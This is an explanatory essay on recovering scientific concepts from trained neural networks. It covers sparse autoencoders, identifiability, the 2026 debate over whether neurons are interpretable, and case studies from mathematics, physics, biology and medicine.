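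Posner and colleagues cite a systematic study of the attention patterns in these models, which found circuits that reflect co-expression rather than the causal pathways of gene regulation. They also cite a study in which the foundation models were no better than simpler methods at predicting what happens to other genes when biologists deliberately disturb one.

The two findings support each other. Attention patterns can be misleading, so the first study might have missed information about regulation elsewhere in the network. But a model that used such information should have had an advantage in predicting the effects of disturbing a gene. Some of the information may still be present in the activations without affecting the predictions.

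For BPNet, the direction of causation was known before training, because a DNA sequence can affect protein binding but binding doesn't change the sequence. In the single-cell data, the inputs and targets are both gene activities, and either could be the cause. Experiments that disturb genes could show which it is, but a larger dictionary of features would not.

Posner and colleagues conclude more broadly that researchers cannot simply extract explanations after training unless something in the training encouraged them. This seems right for the single-cell models but too strong as a general rule. Davies and colleagues got their clue to the natural slope from an ordinary network trained only to predict.

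### Why two dictionaries can disagree

Suppose a researcher analysing the three proteins in the earlier example had allowed only two features, in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). With f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = x₂, this smaller dictionary also reconstructs all the activations exactly. But the third protein, (3, 4), now activates both features, while in the larger dictionary it activates neither. The first feature therefore has a different meaning in the two dictionaries, even though its direction is the same. A biologist studying it would find that the first and third proteins activate it in the smaller dictionary, but only the first does in the larger one.

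Chance can also change the features. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) cites evidence that the same autoencoder can find very different features in the same data when it starts from different random weights. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same language model also reported different results. These differences matter in practice because strengthening "the same" concept in two dictionaries can change the activations in different ways. By contrast, BPNet's motifs changed little when the researchers retrained it.

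Squires and Ravikumar treat concepts as hidden causes that produce the activations, and ask when the activations are enough to determine the concepts. In one of their examples, an activation takes one of two values, u or v, each half of the time. Here are two explanations:

- Concept a is present three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest. Concept b is present the remaining quarter and always produces v.
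- Concept c is present half of the time and always produces u. Concept d is present the other half and always produces v.

Both explanations predict exactly the same data, so collecting more data will never show which is right. In the first explanation, a appears with u in ¾ × ⅔ = ½ of all cases, which leaves ½ for v. But the meaning of v depends on the explanation, since a case with v is equally likely to be a or b under the first and is certainly d under the second.

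Assumptions about the concepts can settle which candidates are real. Suppose two concepts, c₁ and c₂, vary independently, each following a bell curve with the same spread, and the activations are a linear mixture of them. The combinations (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2 then also vary independently and follow bell curves with that spread. They explain the activations equally well, so nobody can tell which pair is real. If each concept is instead usually absent, with a value of zero, the pairs can be distinguished by their sparsity. The original pair is sparser because both combinations are non-zero when only c₁ is present.

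The paper's main theorem generalizes this to families of explanations that share the same kind of noise. It considers every way of redefining the concepts that fits both the assumptions about how they vary and the assumptions about how they produce activations. If all of these redefinitions are harmless, such as swapping two names, the concepts are identifiable. Klindt and colleagues connect superposition to the same theory and to compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal from fewer measurements than it has unknowns. Such recovery is possible when only a few of the unknowns are nonzero.

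These results hold for unlimited data and a perfect fit. In practice, two training runs may stop at different imperfect dictionaries even if the best one is unique. The theory also cannot show that the concepts in a protein or a cell meet its assumptions. Genes in one pathway are often active together, for instance, so a method that assumes independent concepts could give a stable but wrong answer. A feature that appears in every run is a better candidate for study than one that appears once, but all the runs may share a mistaken assumption.

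### The dispute over legible neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, questioned the reason for using sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that neurons are mostly understandable on their own and that researchers misread the classic evidence against this. He calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image model, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper he co-wrote presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he clarified in a 30 October revision that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which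 have the V shape in common.

Cammarata proposes that neurons gain meanings by branching. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list might think its items were unrelated.

He also blames the design of early models. When he and his colleagues first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. He reports that in a model with the same size and training data but later improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

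For language models, he counts poles as well as neurons. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each of these two poles may respond to something different.

| Model and year of the audit | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons | 1.7% interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 sampled neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood |

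The blog thezvi, which quotes the Qwen3-32B estimates, points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The model, the tools, the standard and the unit all changed. The unit matters because a neuron with one meaning at each end has two meanings, but it counts as two poles with one meaning each. The GPT-2 XL figures at least concern the same model. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about two percentage points, so chance in selecting them cannot explain the rise to 70%, though a looser definition of "one main meaning" could explain part of it.

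Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raises this objection among others. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still seem to him to mix concepts.

Nanda also doubts that knowing a neuron's main meaning is enough. Hindustan Times reports his concern that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but be unable to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could, together with one for socks, play a part in a plan to take over the world. Head Topics reports the related objection that a full understanding has to explain how neurons work together in circuits.

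Other research gives each side some support. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each position separately, give as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder does. They used those neurons to trace circuits that affect a model's output. By contrast, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons. That study looked at early layers, while Cammarata's point about architecture mostly concerns late ones, so both could be right.

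Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests a way to reconcile the two views. A transformer's layers communicate through the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors expects the network to fit extra concepts into this stream by overlapping them, because it most needs space there, but not into the MLP neurons, where the overlap would cause too much noise. If so, sparse autoencoders would remain useful for the residual stream, where the protein projects applied them.

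### What legible neurons would mean for unfamiliar concepts

If neurons are good units of analysis, researchers would have one less source of disagreement, because a trained network's neurons are fixed, while two teams that train sparse autoencoders on it may get different features. A newly trained network could still have different neurons, so researchers would need to check whether a concept found in one network also appears in others.

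A neuron can be legible without representing anything new. If auditors can say what 90% of the poles do, they already understand the concepts involved, at least once someone points them out. Cammarata describes a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than an expensive alternative. English has no word for this feeling, but most people will recognise it. Hewitt and colleagues might still give it a new name, although people already have the concept.

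He also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose shared by dogs, cars and other objects, and he believes nobody had noticed these neurons before. This is a discovery about the network, since people already had the concept of a pose. Language models learn from human writing and image models from photographs of familiar things, so we should expect them to learn mostly familiar concepts. There is no similar reason to expect a model trained on DNA or proteins to share human categories, so we can infer little about it from the Qwen3-32B percentages.

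Unfamiliar concepts may be concentrated among the neurons that the audits could not explain. Cammarata writes that an apparent mixture of meanings often reflects the observer's lack of a good explanation. He says that he saw the V shape within a few seconds of looking for a single idea, though experts had missed it for years. He could name it because people already know what a V looks like. The examples for a concept that people lack would seem just as unrelated, and no familiar word would come to mind however long they looked. But the 2% to 4% of poles that remain unexplained may also be noise, and an audit that sorts poles by whether people understand them cannot distinguish noise from unfamiliar concepts.

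Nanda's complaint about loose definitions is even more relevant here, because a biologist or language model can usually come up with something that a mixed list of protein sequences has in common. The V shape is convincing because it also predicts which new images will activate the neuron. A proposed biological concept would similarly have to predict the feature's activity on new sequences, and then an experiment would have to show that the concept matters in cells as well as in the model.

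His worry about completeness matters less for this purpose. Someone who wants to guarantee that a model is safe has to account for everything a neuron might do, including in rare combinations with other neurons. A biologist looking for a new mechanism can ignore most of the network. If one feature leads to a clear hypothesis about which amino acids keep a protein stable, the biologist can change those amino acids and measure the result, even if the feature also does things nobody understands.

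## What made the concepts recoverable

The knot project had four advantages: its inputs had names, its data were exact, a computer could produce more data, and a proof could settle the question. The table shows which of these advantages other projects shared.

| Project | Did the inputs have names? | What mattered | Noise in the target | Source of new examples | Check without the network | Result |
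|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knot signature | Yes | Three measurements | None | Computation | Proof | New quantity and theorem |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials | Not in the network's input | One type of swap | None | Computation | Proof and millions of computed cases | Definition, proved formula, open conjecture |
| Hyperbolic volume | Yes | One value of the Jones polynomial | None | Computation | 1.7 million knots | Approximate formula |
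| Dark-matter halos | Yes | Masses and distances | None (simulated) | New simulations | Dense halos left out of the fit | Formula |
| Dusty plasma | Yes | Positions and particle size | Low | New experiments | Earlier experiments, for one finding | Measured relations, no law |
| Protein binding to DNA | No | Motifs and their spacing | Moderate | New experiments | Gene editing, a separate statistical method | Named motifs and a spacing rule |
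| Cancer survival | No | Tumour cells beside fat, among others | High | New patients | Scoring by pathologists | Named pattern |
| Judges' decisions | No | Grooming, heavy-facedness and much unnamed | High | New hearings | Ratings by other people | Two named features |
| Chess | Yes | Unknown | None (AlphaZero's own choices) | Self-play | None for the concept itself | Examples only |
| Transformer trained on orbits | Yes | Unknown | None (simulated) | Simulation | Newton's law | No formula |
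| Single-cell gene activity | Yes | Genes that rise and fall together | Some | New experiments | Disturbing genes | No new concept |

### Testing each condition

Most of these projects differ in several respects, so comparing two of them rarely isolates one cause. But if a project succeeded without a certain condition, that condition isn't necessary.

Researchers can recover a concept even when the network's inputs are not named. BPNet led to an exact spacing rule, although a single base of DNA means nothing by itself. Named inputs are also not enough to make a concept recoverable, since every input to the single-cell models is a named gene, but they do save researchers the step of grouping and naming high-scoring positions. People also seem to need some vocabulary for the parts the analysis picks out, even if the network never receives it. The mathematicians could restore the labels on their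 permutations, and the people who compared faces had ordinary words for them. The chess players had no description of what their puzzles had in common, and they came away with only examples.

A concept is easier to recover when few inputs matter, but their number depends partly on how people present the data. In the hyperbolic-volume project, the number of inputs fell from 18 to one after the researchers changed how they presented the Jones polynomial. A concept can also be useful when it is only part of the answer. The natural slope led to a theorem, even though later networks predict the signature much better than the slope does.

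Concepts can be recovered without an exact target. Survival after cancer is very noisy, yet the survival model still led to a pattern that pathologists can score. An exact target also doesn't guarantee recovery, as the transformer trained on orbits shows. Noise mainly limits how precisely anyone can test a concept. Suppose two formulas differ by 0.1 in some range. With an exact target, one example from that range decides between them. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the average of n measurements has a standard error of 1/√n, so it takes about 400 measurements for the difference to reach two standard errors.

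A network also has to learn the relationship before anyone can extract it. Williamson advises mathematicians to choose problems with many inputs, in which small changes to the input seldom change the answer. Speech recognition is an example, because people can understand speech through a lot of noise. Williamson and two colleagues had little luck training a network on the Möbius function in number theory, whose value often changes from one whole number to the next. The function is 0 for whole numbers divisible by the square of a prime, and otherwise 1 or −1 depending on whether the number of prime factors is even or odd, so its values from 30 to 33 are −1, −1, 0 and 1. He thinks the Kazhdan–Lusztig problem, in which a complicated graph leads to a fairly simple polynomial, is more like image recognition. He warns that his advice is only a rule of thumb, because networks evaluate Go positions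 well even though small changes to a position can matter a great deal.

New examples have done more to correct concepts than to produce them. Specially designed knots refuted the first conjecture about the signature, while the halo formula is still based on one simulation. The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. Williamson describes transformers that the researcher Charton trained to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices. One trained on matrices with random entries between −10 and 10 did badly on matrices whose eigenvalues were all positive. Another, trained on matrices with more extreme eigenvalues, did well on those matrices even though its training data contained none of them.

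The training task has to require the concept. The solar-system network of Lemos and colleagues needed something that played the role of a force, but the transformer could, in principle, do its task using ellipses alone.

Network design is the only condition that researchers have tested while holding almost everything else constant. Cranmer and colleagues recovered force laws only when they restricted their graph network's messages, although the unrestricted version predicted the motion of springs just as well. They needed the restriction because they looked for forces in hidden messages, which can encode a force in countless ways. Davies and colleagues used an ordinary design for their knot network, but they scored its inputs, which mean the same thing whatever the network does with them. Design therefore matters much more for reading activations than for scoring inputs.

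The network must therefore learn the relationship, and people must be able to check the result without the network. The need for a vocabulary is less certain, because chess is the only case that clearly lacked one. The other conditions make success more likely or the concept more exact. Researchers can change the encoding, the training task and the network's design, but noise, the difficulty of getting new examples and the possibility of a proof depend on the problem itself.

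### What the experts supplied

The knot network never output the natural slope, and it is unclear whether the network represented the slope internally. The linear model based on the slope was as accurate as the network, but two functions can be equally accurate without working in the same way.

One test would be to change the inputs while keeping the slope the same. With λ = 4 and μ = 1 + i, the slope is 4 × 1/2 = 2. Doubling both gives λ = 8 and μ = 2 + 2i, and the slope is still 8 × 2/8 = 2. A network that relied only on the slope would make the same prediction for both pairs, though its activations might not contain the slope as a separate quantity.

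The formula for the slope came from the mathematicians' knowledge of geometry. Williamson calls the step from a trained network to human understanding notoriously difficult, and says that getting from the salient subgraphs to the conjecture in the permutation project took considerable work. The knowledge needed is not always specialised, though, since ordinary participants recruited online named the facial features.

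### Evidence that links a model to the world

Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn about the world from a network they do not understand. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model with the phenomenon, rather than the network's opacity.

She begins with a simple model. The social scientist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. This showed how mild individual preferences could segregate a neighbourhood, but not that they had done so anywhere. Showing that they had required evidence about why people move, which came only years later and was limited. It makes no difference whether the model is run with coins or on a computer.

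Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already know a good deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer.
- Deep Patient predicts diseases from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
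- A third network judges sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. With five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time, and a lesbian from a straight woman 83% of the time. Its creators took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures.

Sullivan thinks people can learn the most about the phenomenon from the melanoma network and the least from the sexual orientation network. The networks are equally opaque, so something other than opacity must explain the difference.

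This comparison shows that the link matters, but it cannot rule out that opacity matters too, because opacity is the same in all three cases. The experiments by Cranmer and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of opacity, because the data stayed the same and only the more readable networks yielded force laws. Opacity and link uncertainty are also hard to separate. For example, someone who finds that a network relies on grooming learns about both the network and its link to the world.

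In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2025) raises another objection, that what people usually lack is knowledge of the mechanism behind a dependency the network has found. She compares networks to phenomenological models, which fit the data without describing what produces them. The dusty-plasma result matches her description well, since the experiments relate a particle's charge to its mass, but nobody knows why the two are related.

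A formula can also let us calculate a quantity without explaining it. Posner and colleagues recall the classic example of a flagpole and its shadow. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate either length from the other, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the other way around.

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that explaining a network after training can give people a weak grasp of how its parts and behaviour are connected, but not an understanding of why it behaves as it does.

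### Keeping discovery and justification apart

Duede uses his distinction between discovery and justification to answer philosophers who are pessimistic about opaque networks. He thinks these philosophers overlook how scientists use the networks. In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, Mizrahi turns the distinction into a guideline that scientists should use opaque systems for discovery but not for justification.

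In practice, an idea can be hard to separate from the evidence for it. BPNet's scores helped select the motifs that supported its own spacing rule, and in the chess study AlphaZero determined which moves counted as correct. The networks' opacity therefore affected the evidence as well as the idea. Mizrahi's guideline is still useful because it shows which step to repeat without the network. A separate statistical method has done this for the spacing of DNA motifs.

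### Building explanations in during training

Posner and colleagues argue that interpretation describes the model and not the world, so researchers should encourage explanatory structure during training. Their proposed system would learn three things together: variables, reusable mechanisms that act on them, and a record of which variables fill which roles in each situation. Training would minimise

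complexity of the parts + penalty for failing to reuse them + prediction error in every system

For example, one mechanism might take two masses and the distance between them and return the gravitational force. The system could apply it to the Earth and the Moon, then to the Sun and Jupiter, without relearning gravity. The graph network of Cranmer and colleagues already does something similar on a small scale, because it applies one message function to every pair of particles and its training can penalise large messages.

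Posner and colleagues acknowledge that no existing system does everything they propose, and that ordinary models might develop some of these properties just by getting larger. The main danger of their approach is that the structure they build in may be wrong, as Newton's third law would have been for the dusty plasma. A general preference for simplicity and reuse is safer than a specific law, but it could still mislead researchers who study a system with many exceptions. Posner and colleagues also note that most successful searches for equations have rediscovered known physical laws. In those cases, researchers can tell whether they have built in the right assumptions.

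### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues think people need new words for concepts that machines have and people lack. A long description might work instead, but it would be hard to combine with other ideas. Without the word "house", English could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They also argue that people can learn only concepts just beyond what they already know, which is a reason to teach chess champions rather than beginners.

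The method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In one test the word stood for variety. The language model Gemma usually picks 5 or 7 when guessing a number from 1 to 9, so it has only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number within 100 guesses. Random guessing would have a 69% chance within ten. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

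That test and another on the length of answers each taught a human concept to a machine. Only one experiment tried to teach people a concept from the machine. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each request, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to capture the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They then used the word to ask for answers that were "extremely" good or "extremely not" good. Gemma scored the first kind 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2. A highly rated recipe for tiramisu was effusive, while the opposite request produced a refusal to give a recipe. The difference in scores is small, and the researchers could describe what they saw in ordinary English.

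A new word for one of Gemma's concepts lets people refer to the concept, but they still need Gemma to apply it. A name for one of AlphaZero's concepts would have the same limit, whereas "natural slope" comes with a definition. New words will therefore probably help most once people can recognise the concept.

### The attempts that nobody publishes

All these comparisons depend on which projects people publish. Suppose researchers try extraction on 100 problems, 80 with exact targets and 20 with noisy ones, and succeed with a fifth of each kind. If they publish only the successes, readers will see 16 with exact targets and four with noisy ones, and might conclude that exact targets help, although the success rate is the same for both. Publishing the failures would correct this mistake, but researchers seldom do.

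Some projects report part of what failed. Schut and colleagues state how many candidate chess concepts their filters removed, and the PatternMiner study shows that small models clearly helped produce a new theorem on only one of its five problems.

In 2023, after taking part in one of the best-known successes, Williamson wrote that he still found it hard to use deep learning in his own research, and that he hoped to see more cases in which saliency led to new conjectures and theorems. The criterion for sorting quivers is a later example, but nobody knows how many other attempts failed. To estimate the success rate, researchers would have to fix a list of problems in advance and publish every outcome.

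### Finding one concept or all of them

A low success rate does not undermine a discovery. A mathematician who tries 50 problems and proves one new theorem still has a theorem. But someone auditing a network to find out whether it is safe or reliable enough to use has to worry about what the analysis missed.

Suppose a network uses 1,000 concepts and a method finds 900 of them. A scientist then has 900 ideas to test and may need only one. But if one of the 1,000 is dangerous and the method misses concepts at random, an auditor has a 10% chance of missing it. The chance is higher if dangerous concepts are rarely active or hard to name.

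The auditor also has less protection against mistakes than the scientist, whose false leads can be exposed by a proof or a new experiment. The auditor can check a claim that a network ignores a patient's race, for example, only by studying the network. But the auditor wants a description of the model, so the complaint that interpretation describes the model and not the world does not apply.

Hewitt and colleagues doubt that even a complete map of a network's features and circuits would be enough to understand it. Biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* and still lack a meaningful understanding of how its nervous system works. Hewitt and colleagues prefer words at a useful level of abstraction, which suit discovery better than auditing because they leave out detail.

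People with these two aims may focus on different parts of the same analysis. Researchers looking for a new warning sign in colorectal cancer could concentrate on tumour cells beside fat. A hospital deciding whether to base treatment on the network's risk scores would also need to know why partly out-of-focus images were linked to lower risk, and what caused the variation in scores that none of the clusters explained.
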